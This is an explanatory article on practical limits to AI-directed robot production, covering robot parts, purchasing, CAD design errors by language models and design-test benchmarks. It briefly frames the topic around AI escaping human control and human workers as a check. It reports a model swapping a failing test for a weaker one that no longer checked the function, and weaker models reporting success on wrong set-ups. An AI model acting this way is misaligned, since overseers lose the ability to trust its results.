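# Engineering limits on robot production directed by AI systems

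## What would it mean for an AI system to direct robot production?

AI-directed production is manufacturing in which AI systems make the design, purchasing and scheduling decisions, whether people or machines do the physical work. If it needs no human labour at all, it is autonomous production. Robots are an unusual product because a finished robot can work in the factory that made it and help build more robots. This loop interests people who study economic growth and people who worry that AI systems could escape human control.

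Engineering friction is any practical obstacle in design, supply, hardware or manufacturing that slows, caps or prevents robot production and that nobody set up as a safeguard. For example, two parts may not fit together, the only supplier of a gearbox may have a waiting list, or a motor may overheat. How much friction an AI system would meet depends on what a robot consists of and what it takes to make one, and both are easiest to see in a particular robot.

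### The parts of a robot

Arcadian is a humanoid, a robot of roughly human shape and size that can work in places built for people. It is small, standing 1.11 metres at the shoulder and weighing 20 kg, and it costs about $6,800 to build. Shen, Ramos Salinas and colleagues (*Arcadian*, 2026) released the drawings, parts list, instructions and software that another laboratory would need to copy it.

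An actuator drives each of its nineteen powered joints. An actuator is a compact unit that usually holds a motor, a reducer, bearings and a position sensor in one housing. *The 'Muscles and Joints' of Humanoid Robots* (Li, 2025) describes one common type, in which the motor provides the power, the reducer adjusts speed and torque, and the sensor measures the joint's position.

The reducer is there because small electric motors spin fast and push weakly, while a leg has to move slowly and push hard. A reducer is a precision gearbox that trades speed for torque, which is turning force, measured in newton-metres. With a ratio of N to 1, the output turns N times more slowly and, friction aside, delivers N times the torque. The actuator in Arcadian's knee gives at most 40 newton-metres and turns at up to 17.6 radians per second, a little under three turns per second. An extra 2.5-to-1 gear stage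 outside the housing raises the available torque to 100 newton-metres, about what it takes to hold up a 10 kg weight at the end of a level arm one metre long, but lowers the top speed to just over one turn per second.

Bearings keep the turning parts in line and let them turn easily under load. The bearings in Arcadian's hips, knees and waist contain crossed rollers instead of balls, because rollers carry more weight. The position sensor, or encoder, usually sits on the motor's shaft, ahead of the reducer, where a small movement of the joint produces a large movement of the motor. According to the engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, this gives a humanoid such as HRP-2 an accuracy of a few thousandths of a degree at the joint. But the joint's angle is then inferred from the motor's, and the result is wrong when parts bend or gears have play.

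Robot joints can be built from ordinary parts. For a still smaller robot, Chi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite*, priced the parts in one large joint at $188 in the United States: $129 for a drone motor, $19 for the circuit that drives it, $23 for bearings, $3 for the position sensor, $4 for the 3D-printed parts, and the rest for screws and cables. The robot's 22 actuators, which come in two sizes, make up about four-fifths of its $4,312 cost.

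The controller works at two levels. A small circuit at each joint regulates the motor's current so that the joint moves towards a commanded angle. A main computer sends out those angles. Arcadian's does so 50 times a second for the legs and waist, using a program that learned to walk in simulation. The battery powers everything, and on the robot that Chi and colleagues built it lasts about half an hour. Arcadian has no hands yet, so it could not take much part in building another Arcadian. Its designers plan to add wrists and hands in the next versions.

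### From requirement to repair

Production starts with a requirement. Shen and colleagues set out to make a robot about a metre tall that a laboratory with few tools could reproduce, so they ruled out custom actuators and circuit boards, and any part that needs computer-controlled milling. An AI system could write a requirement like this from a computer, but somebody in the workshop would have to tell it or show it what the workshop contains.

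Design turns the requirement into a CAD (computer-aided design) model, a file that specifies the exact geometry of every part. A printed plastic shell is too weak for a walking leg, so the Michigan group embedded aluminium plates about 3 mm thick in the plastic, along the lines that carry the load. They then simulated the shin with and without the plate, under a load equal to the weight of the whole robot. The plate made the shin 8.3 times as stiff and cut the peak stress in the plastic by nearly half. This step requires no physical work, and AI systems already attempt similar design tasks.

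The bill of materials comes from the CAD model and lists every part, with quantities, needed for one unit. Compiling it is clerical work, and buying the parts seems to be too, at least for a small robot. Chi and colleagues bought theirs from ordinary online shops and electronics distributors, and most arrived within a week. An AI system with a means of payment could place the same orders.

A purchase requires a willing seller, however. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, has drafted a Model Law on Automated Contracting that states may choose to enact. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. But nothing in the Model Law obliges anyone to sell, give credit or ship abroad. It also assumes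 that someone is using the system, and it is not obvious how it would apply to an AI system buying on its own account. Governments can restrict purchases too, and Shen and colleagues give import restrictions as one reason why American laboratories cannot simply buy a finished Chinese humanoid.

From part making onward, the work is physical. A jet of water and grit cuts Arcadian's aluminium plates, but it leaves slightly tapered holes in which a bearing will not sit properly. The builder therefore cuts each hole too small and reams it, or enlarges it with a finishing tool, to bring it within tolerance, the permitted deviation from its stated size. The builder then coats the plate with acrylic so that plastic will stick to it. A 3D printer builds half of the shell and pauses while the builder lays the plate in the cavity and lets it warm for several minutes, then prints the rest of the shell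 over it. Last, the builder presses the bearings into the reamed holes. An AI system could write the cutting file, the printing file and the pause command, but a person or a machine would still have to place the plate in the cavity.

Assembly works the same way. A person builds Arcadian by following an online guide that lists the parts and fasteners for each stage in order. Chi and colleagues took about three days to assemble their robot.

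Only some of the testing can be done in software. In simulation, Arcadian moved a box from a table to a rack in all 60 trials, and a computer can run such trials overnight. To measure the real motors' torque, the team had to bolt each type to a test bench against a second motor. They also had the finished robot walk across a room, turn round and walk back, using a camera system to track its speed and body height. It completed the walk, though its designers call its walking "not yet perfect". An AI system can choose the tests and interpret the measurements, but somebody still has to mount the motors and pick up the robot when it falls. In factories, some fault diagnosis is already moving to software, and NVIDIA (2026) says it offers agents that investigate failed circuit boards.

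Robots also need repairs once they are in use. The owner of an Arcadian can print a new shell or replace a plastic gear with a metal one, and a broken actuator on the Berkeley robot can be replaced. It may be possible to diagnose a failure from data, but someone has to replace the part by hand, and this work recurs for as long as the robot is in use.

### Who decides and who does the work

The phrase "AI builds robots" covers arrangements that have little in common. In the most modest, an engineer makes the decisions and uses AI for part of the work. In *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (2026), for example, a language model helps write an engineering model that people can check and revise before a conventional optimiser settles the design.

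In AI-directed production with human workers, the AI system makes the decisions and people carry them out. *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), from MIT, is the clearest current case in robotics. The researchers gave AI agents (programs built on language models that can run software and act on the results) a stock of toy-brick parts and motors and a set of obstacles for the robots to cross. The agents designed the robots and wrote their motor programs. One agent also asked for measurements, such as how much weight a joint holds before it gives, and people took them. People then built 135 of the robots by hand from software-generated instructions, which took an estimated 240 hours including repairs and testing. The researchers had chosen the tasks and supplied the parts, so the agents never had to buy anything.

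The best example of an AI system handling purchasing and staff is a shop. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes how the start-up Andon Labs gave an AI agent $100,000, a corporate card and a San Francisco store to run with two employees. The agent posted the vacancies, interviewed applicants by phone, chose whom to hire and found contractors to paint the walls. The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?* reports that the agent struggled with permits and that its makers had to help with signing the lease. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that the agent recommended dismissing an employee who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, and that humans reviewed and carried out the decision. Although a shop is far simpler than a factory, people still stepped in when the agent had to deal with a landlord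 or an authority, or when an employer had to act formally.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its publisher labels a rough research note, predicts that AI systems will direct human workers before factories become autonomous, because this requires better software but not better robots. Workers might wear cameras and microphones while an AI system advises them in real time. The number of workers a system needs matters for safety because each of them can refuse, and a system that needs only a few has fewer people to persuade, pay or coerce.

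Autonomous production removes people altogether. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposes testing for it by asking how much a sector would produce if every human were taken out. She argues that every major sector today would produce nothing. The test is hard to pass because it covers the whole supply chain. Forethought describes sets of factories whose machines make parts for other machines, and which can reproduce themselves only as a group. For Arcadian, that would mean making the printer, the water jet, the motors and the aluminium as well as the robot.

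Real factories fall between these descriptions. In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou with a planned capacity of 10,000 humanoids a year. According to the company, as reported in Free Press Journal's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, software schedules the work and distributes materials, UBTECH's own robots load and carry parts, and final assembly uses robotic arms, driverless vehicles and lifting aids. UBTECH calls this robots building robots. MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) notes that people still work there and that the company has not disclosed how much the robots do by themselves. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how the plant would do on Cotra's test.

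### Delay, cap and barrier

It is hard to draw conclusions from a list of obstacles because they affect output in different ways. A delay makes production start later, a cap keeps output from rising above some level, and a barrier prevents production entirely.

Suppose an AI system plans to run a factory that makes 1,000 robots a month. If a gear-grinding machine arrives nine months late and everything then goes to plan, the late machine has caused a delay. If the factory opens on time but the world's spare supply of magnets is enough for only 400 robots a month, however many assembly lines it adds, the magnet supply is a cap. If the design depends on a reducer from a single firm that will not sell, and neither the AI system nor anyone else can make a substitute, the missing reducer is a barrier, and the factory produces nothing.

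After one year the late factory has made 3,000 robots and the factory short of magnets has made 4,800, so the delay has reduced output more. The two totals are equal at 15 months. After ten years the late factory has made 111,000 of the 120,000 robots it planned, and the other has made only 48,000. People who agree on all these facts could still disagree about which obstacle matters, depending on whether they care about the coming year or the coming decade. The labels can also change. If a new magnet plant opens in the fourth year, the cap was temporary, and a barrier that somebody eventually gets around was a long delay.

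Much of the disagreement about AI and robots concerns which of these labels fits. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that things in the physical world take far longer than people in software expect. His example is a delivery robot that worked well six years ago and is still not everywhere. He doubts that humanoids will soon match the human hand, and he thinks repair may matter as much as dexterity, since a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth having. He also points to tacit knowledge, which skilled workers have but manuals don't record. Lee's median guess for AI systems that can sustain and expand themselves without people is 50 years, with a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. He expects that for a long time machines will do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and a person will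 do the rest. If he is right, the supply of willing people would remain a cap on output.

Cotra thinks the same milestone will more likely than not be reached within ten years. She suspects that humanoids are of little use today mainly because their software is poor, and software is improving quickly. She also thinks AI systems could acquire tacit knowledge through training or work it out by trial and error. In Planned Obsolescence, she doubts that physical bottlenecks, regulation or cultural resistance would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist.

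Neither denies that the friction is real, but they disagree about whether it would restrain an AI system that set out to produce robots on its own or only slow it down. The answer depends on how large each obstacle is, what could remove it, and how long that would take.

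## Do robot designs made by AI models fit together and work?

An AI system depends less on others during design than at any other stage of robot production, but design mistakes get more expensive the later they are found. If a bracket's screw holes are 2 mm out of place, correcting the file costs nothing. Somebody loses an afternoon if the mistake is found when fitting the first bracket, and the loss is far greater if a supplier has already cut ten thousand.

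A complete robot design contains a CAD model, drawings, a bill of materials, calculations of weight, strength and power, and usually a simulation model in which a control program learns to move the robot. The design is inconsistent if these parts can't all describe the same robot. For example, if the bill of materials lists a motor with four screw holes, the CAD model needs four matching holes and the simulation needs that motor's mass and torque.

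### Ways in which a design can fail to add up

Two parts of a design may overlap, because a solid in a CAD file is only a boundary with coordinates and nothing stops two solids from occupying the same space. A picture of the outside often doesn't show the overlap. *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra got the profile of a dovetail joint wrong, so the two halves overlapped instead of fitting together.

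Mounting holes cause trouble because they have to match their screws in number, position, direction, diameter and depth. *MUSE* (Dong, Zeng et al., 2026) compared the holes that AI models drew with those in reference designs. Most of the models tended to draw too few. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 typically drew the right number with about the right diameter, but in some designs it made them too shallow, so a screw would hit the bottom before it clamped anything.

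A part specified by an AI model may not exist. In *How Can Large Language Models Help Humans in Design and Manufacturing?*, Makatura, Foshey and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, what to buy for an indoor drone that could fly at 30 miles per hour. Four of the ten parts it chose had serious errors. Two were not made by the manufacturer it named, a third duplicated a circuit board that came with another item, and the fourth was a radio transmitter that it misidentified as a transmitter and receiver. The researchers also asked for the fittings for a home carbonation system from McMaster-Carr, a supplier of industrial parts. GPT-4's descriptions of nearly all the fittings were specific enough to identify a single catalogue item, but four of its five part numbers were wrong.

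So GPT-4 had a good idea of what sort of part the job needed and a poor memory for what the part was called. That weakness matters less today, because an AI agent can search a catalogue instead of recalling it. (Whether a part that exists is for sale is a question of supply, not of design.)

The drone also shows how a design's drawing, parts list and simulation can come to differ. Makatura and colleagues corrected the parts list and had GPT-4 design a frame to carry the parts. The screw holes for the motors ran into the bar of the frame, and the researchers reshaped the end of the bar by hand because they found the problem hard to explain to GPT-4. They then had GPT-4 write a simulation model of the same drone. Subtracting one shape from another is difficult in the file format for such models, so the researchers left the holes out. A simulated drone flies just as well without screw holes,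 so simulated flights would not reveal that one was missing.

The simulation had other faults. GPT-4's first description of how the parts connect gave the robot two separate starting points, which the format does not allow. The published script also gives the battery, a block of 70 by 35 by 33 mm, a mass of 15 grams. That makes it about a fifth as dense as water, far too light for a lithium battery. The real drone still took off, hovered and landed, because people had corrected the frame and the drone flew on a ready-made controller rather than on anything tuned in the simulation. A wrong mass would matter more for a humanoid that learns to walk in simulation, because its controller would be trained on that mass.

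### How one choice changes the others

A motor that is too weak for its robot is harder to spot, because nothing is wrong with the motor. The fault lies in the combination. The appendix to *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* contains equations for a quadcopter, a drone with four propellers, that are simple enough to work through by hand. A quadcopter is a good first case because everything it carries costs power. The power it needs to hover is

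P = (m × g)^1.5 ÷ (η × √(2 × ρ × A))

Here m is the total mass including the payload, g is 9.81 metres per second squared, ρ is the density of air (1.225 kg per cubic metre), A is the area that the four propellers sweep, and η is an efficiency, which the researchers set at 0.55. A propeller holds a drone up by pushing air downwards. Large propellers push a lot of air slowly, which takes less power than pushing a little air fast. The exponent of 1.5 makes power rise faster than mass, so a drone that is 10 per cent heavier needs about 15 per cent more power.

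A 1.0 kg quadcopter with four propellers, each 5 inches across, needs about 158 watts to hover. The propellers sweep 0.0507 square metres in total, and the square root of twice the air density times that area is 0.352. Multiplying by the efficiency gives 0.194. The weight of 9.81 newtons raised to the power of 1.5 is 30.7, and dividing this by 0.194 gives the power in watts.

The equations add 5 watts for electronics and treat only 80 per cent of the battery's listed energy as usable. A 14.8-volt, 1.5 amp-hour battery then supplies 17.8 watt-hours, enough for about 6.5 minutes, so the design fails the 10-minute requirement.

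The obvious remedy is a battery twice as large. If this adds 0.15 kg, the drone weighs 1.15 kg, needs about 195 watts to hover, and can stay up for about 10.6 minutes. That meets the flight time requirement, but the motors may no longer be powerful enough. Together they must continuously supply the power for hovering plus about a watt to overcome air resistance at 5 metres per second. This comes to 40 watts per motor with the old battery and 49 with the new one, so a motor rated at 45 watts, which was adequate before, is now too weak.

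So the designer picks a 50-watt motor. If each new motor weighs 10 grams more than the old one, the drone gains another 40 grams, hovering takes about 206 watts, and each motor must now supply nearly 52 watts, which is more than it can deliver. A slightly stronger motor would be enough, but it must weigh little more, because the flight time has already dropped to 10.1 minutes. The circuit that drives each motor also has to carry the higher current.

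Larger propellers are another solution, and they require different changes. The table compares the options, assuming each extra 1.5 amp-hours of battery weighs 0.15 kg.

| Design | Total mass | Power to hover | Flight time | Continuous power per motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-inch propellers, 1.5 Ah battery | 1.00 kg | 158 W | 6.5 min | 40 W |
| 5-inch propellers, 3.0 Ah battery | 1.15 kg | 195 W | 10.6 min | 49 W |
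| 5-inch propellers, 4.5 Ah battery | 1.30 kg | 235 W | 13.3 min | 59 W |
| 8-inch propellers, 1.5 Ah battery, if nothing else gets heavier | 1.00 kg | 99 W | 10.2 min | 25 W |

The propellers in the last row, which otherwise looks best, are too large for the frame. The equations include a rule that keeps neighbouring propellers from touching, and it requires the diagonal distance between opposite motors to grow from about 200 mm to about 320 mm. A longer frame and larger propellers weigh more, and the design can gain only 17 grams before its flight time drops below 10 minutes.

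An engineer could work all this out in a spreadsheet in a few minutes. Picking parts from a list is hard for an AI model because it has to judge each part together with the others. The problem is larger for a humanoid, where a heavier knee actuator adds load to the hip, ankle and battery.

### Thirty designs by GPT-5.5

The Cornell researchers who developed these equations tested whether a language model could choose compatible parts without them. They gave GPT-5.5 the requirements and parts catalogues for two robots, a small quadcopter and a wheeled robot that follows a line on the floor. The quadcopter needed eight types of component, with 33 to 96 candidates for each, giving more than 77 billion possible combinations. The line follower needed seven types and allowed about 22 trillion combinations. For each robot, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at the cheapest design, five at the fastest and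 five at the one that could carry the most.

The researchers then checked all 30 designs against a full set of constraints, 34 for the quadcopter and 61 for the line follower. They could not verify any design as feasible. Twenty-three broke at least one constraint, and the other seven lacked data that the check required. Fourteen of the 15 line followers broke constraints on motor operation, electrical compatibility, battery life or payload. Nine of the 15 quadcopters broke a constraint, mostly because the motors or the circuits driving them could not handle the power, and the other six lacked data.

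The missing figure was usually a motor's continuous power. Many of the motors GPT-5.5 picked had only a peak power rating in the catalogue. A motor can sustain peak power only briefly before it overheats, but a hovering drone needs power for the whole flight. Some of those seven designs might have flown. But GPT-5.5 could have chosen motors with complete data, because an optimiser, a program that searches the combinations systematically, found feasible quadcopters in the same catalogues.

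*Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* itself raises a serious objection to reading this as 30 bad designs. "Feasible" here means that a design satisfies a particular set of equations, which somebody had to choose. GPT-5.5 drafted them in a separate exercise, and people corrected the draft. An expert independently wrote another set for the line follower. The researchers used an optimiser to find the best designs under each set, then checked those designs against the other set. Of the 69 best designs under the expert's equations, 29 (42 per cent) passed the AI-assisted equations, and another six passed every constraint for which data existed. Of the 34 best designs under the AI-assisted equations, only 7 (20.6 per cent) passed the expert's.

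Battery life caused most of the disagreement. The AI-assisted equations allowed for losses and for the battery not being fully drained, while the expert counted all the listed energy. With a 2.0 amp-hour battery and a total mass of 1.05 kg, the quadcopter flies for 8.1 minutes if 80 per cent of the energy is usable and for 10.1 minutes if all of it is. This difference determines whether it meets a 10-minute requirement. The paper does not treat either set of equations as the truth.

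GPT-5.5 had not seen the constraints that its designs would have to meet, which certainly explains some of the low pass rates. Another cause is that an optimiser looks for the cheapest or fastest design that still passes, so its answers sit close to the limits, and a slightly stricter assumption rules many of them out. GPT-5.5 also had instructions to push for an extreme, and it might have done better if the researchers had asked for a robot with a comfortable margin.

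But the line follower allows a fair comparison, because the expert's equations and GPT-5.5's direct choices were tested with the same AI-assisted check, which neither the expert nor GPT-5.5 had seen. Of the 69 designs from the expert's equations, 29 passed, while none of GPT-5.5's 15 did. Different assumptions can make a good design fail the check sometimes, but they don't easily explain why all 15 failed.

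GPT-5.5 could draft most of the relevant physics but still chose parts that violated it. This suggests that it mainly struggled to satisfy dozens of constraints at once, which an optimiser is designed to do. A person revised the draft equations by adding drag at the robot's rear contact point, making some constants more cautious and using observations of physical robots. Of 43 designs that were optimal under an early version, 19 broke the final constraints. An AI system can use an optimiser for free, but it needs a measurement to find the friction of a particular drivetrain.

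### From a valid shape to a usable part

Designers can choose some parts from a catalogue, but they must draw from scratch the frames, brackets and housings that hold those parts together. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tested how well AI models do this. Eight models were given written briefs and pictures of 300 parts, and each model wrote a program for each part that builds it in CAD software, for a total of 2,400 programs. The benchmark applies several layers of checks, because a part can meet one standard and still be useless by the next.

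| Layer | What has to be true | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L0, valid solid | The program runs and builds a sound solid that survives export to a standard file and back | 1,030 of 2,400 programs |
| L1, requirements | The size and the openings match the brief, walls are at least 1 mm thick, and holes are at least 2 mm wide and at most eight times as deep as wide | 432 of 2,400 programs |
| L2-Z, adjustable dimensions | Changing a named dimension changes the right feature and leaves the rest alone | 41% for the best model |
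| L2-E, edits | The model changes an existing part as instructed without damaging anything else | 72% for the best model |
| L3, behaviour under load | Simulated stress and bending are close to those of the reference part | 46% of comparable cases for the best model |
| A1 and A2, joints | The model finds how two given parts connect, and the joint then moves as it should | 15.8% for the best model |

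The lower rows cover different sets of cases, so the percentages can't be multiplied to give an overall success rate. The drop between the first two rows is the easiest result to interpret. Of the programs that produced a sound solid, 58 per cent produced one that did not meet the brief because it was the wrong size, had a missing or misplaced hole, or had a wall too thin to make.

The layer on adjustable dimensions matters because robots go through many versions. An engineer who switches to a wider motor wants to change one number and have the housing resize to fit. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a program with a named dimension for a chamfer, or bevelled edge. The part passed every check at its original size, but when the evaluators tried six different values for the chamfer, all six produced the same shape because the rest of the program didn't use the number.

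Another program had the opposite fault, with one number controlling too many dimensions. Changing the radius of a flange (a projecting rim) also moved the circle of bolt holes and the base of a cone. Every version ran and looked like a flange. Testing only the original size would not have revealed the problem, but at the smallest radius the stress under load was 3.43 megapascals, compared with 1.15 in the reference part.

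Editing an existing part was easier for all eight models than creating one, but the difference depended on the edit. For one group of source files, edits to a single free-standing body succeeded in 247 of 248 cases. Success fell to between 40 and 46 per cent where the part's history involved joining bodies, cutting into them or building several. Redesigning a robot mostly involves these harder edits, since a new motor mount, for example, has to be joined to an existing leg.

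### Finding where two parts meet

The models did worst on the assembly layers. Singh and colleagues showed each model two parts and asked how they connect. The model had to pick the faces or edges that meet, name the type of joint, such as a hinge or a slider, and place the joint's centre and axis. The centre had to be accurate to within 1 per cent of the part's size and the axis to within 5 degrees. A physics simulator then checked that the joint moved in the directions it should and in no others.

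Most failures happened early. In 542 of 960 requests, the models' first choice included the right pair of faces or edges, but only 143 of those answers also had the right type of joint and the two parts in the right roles. Some of these then placed the joint inaccurately, and 11.5 per cent of all requests passed every step. Gemini 3 Flash did best, passing 19 of 120. A model could often tell that a shaft belongs in a bore but not whether it should turn there, slide, or do both.

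The score is low partly because the marking was strict. The reference answers are joints that designers had used, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not include every joint that would work. Two plates that bolt together may have several suitable pairs of flat faces, and a model that chose a pair not in the reference answers was marked wrong even if its choice was mechanically sound. The 15.8 per cent score is therefore a poor estimate of how often the proposed joints would have worked. Strict marking does not explain errors in the type of joint, such as choosing a hinge where the design needed a slider.

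The more important reservation is that the figures probably understate what a current AI system can do when it has time to check its work. The eight models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were all behind the best systems of autumn 2026. Seven ran with extended reasoning switched off, and Gemini ran with the minimum. Each had one attempt per task and could not look at the result. The figures still show which parts of design are hard for language models.

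Dong and colleagues tested newer models on whole assemblies. Their 106 designs are mostly everyday objects such as chairs, tables and card holders. Each brief lists the components, which of them touch, the type of connection and the clearance it needs, so the model only had to carry out the design. To succeed, it had to write a program that ran and produced sound solids that did not overlap, with the right components connected in the right way. An AI judge that looked at the drawings also had to agree that the object would serve its purpose.

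GPT-5.5 wrote a working program for 77 per cent of the 106 designs and produced valid geometry for 66 per cent, but only 35 per cent passed every check. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote working programs about as often, but only 24 per cent of its designs passed every check. Many of its failures involved overlapping parts, which only 60 per cent of its designs avoided. Newer models have improved quickly. The older GPT-4o produced 2 designs that passed every check, GPT-5.5 produced 37, and GPT-6 Astra produced 61, though the researchers ran Astra through OpenAI's coding tool Codex and the other models through a general service.

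Even a connection of the right type may not fit. For joints in which a rectangular peg enters a slot, Dong and colleagues measured the clearance, which is the width of the slot minus the width of the peg. GPT-5.5's clearances were off by 0.475 mm on average. If a 20 mm peg should have 0.2 mm of clearance, an error of that size makes the peg either 0.275 mm too wide to go in or loose, with a gap of 0.675 mm. A table can tolerate a little looseness, but in a robot's leg the same gap would let the foot move by much more than 0.675 mm, and the position sensor on the motor's side would not detect that movement.

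Robots also tolerate design errors less well because they have so many connections, and accuracy that sounds high for one joint is not enough for a whole machine. If an AI model got each of Arcadian's nineteen joints right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all nineteen right in about 38 per cent of its designs. Real errors tend to repeat, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

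Nobody built the reference designs in MUSE, and its checks cover only the finished position of each part, not whether a person or a machine could put it there. A design can pass such checks and still be impossible to build. The builder of Arcadian's legs, for instance, inserts an aluminium plate during a pause in printing. If the printing plan left out that pause, nobody could build the leg, but a CAD model of the finished leg would look the same.

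Errors in a first draft are not a great obstacle to an AI system building robots, as long as they are found before any parts are made. Human first drafts have errors too, and it is hard to say how far behind the models are because neither CADEngBench nor MUSE tested engineers under the same rules. The benchmark results are more encouraging than the scores alone suggest, because ordinary software found nearly all of these faults, including the overlaps, misplaced holes and unconnected dimensions. An AI system could run the same software on its own drafts. It would still lack facts that no file contains, such as the continuous power of a motor whose maker never published it.

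A mechanism that passes checks on its shape may also fail to do its job. In *Can It Actually Work?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that assemblies that looked right often failed under simulated forces. A structured cycle of physical tests and revisions raised GPT-6 Astra's successes from 8 to 22 out of 46 mechanisms.

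## Can testing and revision repair the faults in AI-made designs?

Engineers expect faults in a first draft and find them by testing. An AI system can do the same in a loop. It generates a design, checks the geometry, simulates the machine under load, reads the report of what failed, and revises. Once a design passes, a person or a machine builds it and measures how it behaves, and the measurements start another round. Each round takes minutes or hours of computing in software but requires parts, labour and often days in a workshop, so it matters a great deal which faults software can find.

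### One round of the loop

One example from the study by Zhang and colleagues is a gripper whose two jaws had to close together on a block, hold it against a pull, release it and repeat the cycle. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 designed a central plunger that moves both jaws using a pair of links.

Checking the geometry is the least demanding step. An assembly needs sound solids that don't overlap and the right connections between them. In *ASSEMCAD* (Dong, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a specification before it draws anything. The specification lists the parts, the places on each part where something attaches, and the type of connection between them. Software then checks that a place labelled as a bore contains a hole, that each connection suits the two places it joins, and that no part is left unattached. It also works out which movements the connections allow and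 measures every overlap. It treats an overlap as a clash unless the overlap is intentional, as when a screw thread engages with a nut. Errors go back to the language model, which corrects the specification.

This system, AssemCAD, produced a working file for 107 of 120 assemblies. A language model that read the programs judged that 105 had the right structure, compared with 80 for the best general-purpose model. But these judgements look unreliable. The judge accepted under 1 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's assemblies, although 85 per cent of Claude's programs ran. A separate judge that looked at pictures rated Claude's assemblies nearly as highly overall as AssemCAD's. The first judge may have favoured the way AssemCAD writes its programs. The researchers call the assemblies "production-ready", but explain in a footnote that the term doesn't cover full optimisation for manufacturing processes,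 materials or tolerances.

The design is next simulated under load. In the gripper's test, one force pulls the plunger while another, of 5 newtons, drags on the block. Twice in a row, the jaws must grip with at least 10 newtons and let the block slip by no more than 1 mm. Fable's first design held the block on the first grip, but the block tipped off its rest when released. The jaws then closed without the block between them, so the second grip measured 0 newtons.

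The report of this failure included a record of the block's movement, which Fable could use to tell whether the reading of zero meant a weak grip or a missing block. Fable widened the contact pads and the block's rest and lowered the limit on the pulling force from 50 to 35 newtons. The second grip then measured 14.4 newtons, and the design passed all 16 checks.

A repair can also break something else. Grok 4.6, a model from xAI, designed a two-cylinder engine linkage whose crank kept reversing instead of turning. It fitted a larger flywheel to carry the crank round, but the flywheel hit a cylinder, so Grok had to move it outward and test the whole machine again. To catch such faults, the researchers' software reran every test after each revision, including those the design had already passed.

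Some parts need a slower kind of simulation, called finite-element simulation, which divides a part into many small pieces and calculates how far each one stretches under load. Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, used it to test GPT-6 Astra's redesigns of a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that a balloon expands inside an artery. Each run took about two hours, and the model was allowed 15. It could change about 1,650 dimensions, but it could not make the stent narrower inside or use more metal. It lowered the strain in the stent's bends by 32 per cent, for $19 in model fees. Tosca, an industrial optimiser, lowered it by about 10 per cent from the same starting design and with the same limit on runs.

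To test whether Astra needed the simulations or already knew how to design a stent, the researchers shuffled the results so that the strain from one bend appeared under the name of another. Astra then stopped aiming its changes at the bends under most strain, which means it had been using the results. But people still wrote the set-up for the simulation, because weaker models accepted wrong set-ups and reported success. An AI system working alone would have to get this step right too, and an error there is dangerous because it would carry into every later test.

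### Tests that cover the whole job

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, FunCADBench, contains 46 kinds of mechanism, from scissors and clamps to a mechanical alarm clock and a coin sorter. Each AI model had three hours per mechanism. The tests must allow for different solutions, since one alarm clock may run on a falling weight and another on a spring. The researchers therefore specified what each mechanism must do, and a second AI agent worked out where to push, pull and measure on each design.

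Astra rose from 8 successes to 22, and Grok from 10 to 19, once they had a set of tests that covered everything the mechanism had to do. Both models already had a simulator when they scored the lower figures, so having one does not explain the improvement.

| Help that the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements only | 1 of 46 | 3 of 46 |
| Requirements and a simulator, with tests of the model's own choosing | 8 of 46 | 10 of 46 |
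| Tests of every required function, reporting only pass or fail | 0 of 46 | 8 of 46 |
| Tests of every required function, reporting what went wrong | 22 of 46 | 19 of 46 |
| The same, with eight separate attempts | not tested | 24 of 46 |
| The same, with up to eight attempts and records of earlier ones | not tested | 36 of 46 |

When the models chose their own tests, they tended to test parts of a design separately and not the whole design working together. Astra ran its alarm clock's timekeeping mechanism for ten simulated minutes and tested the striker separately. It never tested setting the alarm, letting it ring and stopping it while the clock kept time, and in the finished design a wheel ran into the alarm lever. When Grok's test of a ratchet screwdriver under load crashed for numerical reasons, Grok replaced it with a much shorter test that ran but no longer checked whether the screwdriver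 drove a screw.

Astra's score of zero with only pass-or-fail results includes many designs that were never fully tested. It stopped early on 43 of the 46 mechanisms, typically with more than two of its three hours left, and submitted partial results. Grok continued until its time ran out on 36 mechanisms and still did less than half as well as it had with full reports. A pass-or-fail result is of limited use without some evidence about why a design failed.

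Grok's repeated attempts are the most encouraging result for an AI system that has time to keep trying. A single attempt solved 19 mechanisms, and eight independent attempts together solved 24. When each attempt could read the records of the earlier ones, Grok solved 36. Most of the gain came from keeping notes, which takes an AI system almost no effort.

The loop works badly on the most complex mechanisms. In a single attempt, Fable solved 32 mechanisms, the most of the four models. These included 27 of the 31 that the researchers classed as low or medium in complexity, but only 5 of the 15 most complex. Astra solved one of those 15, and Grok and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 solved none.

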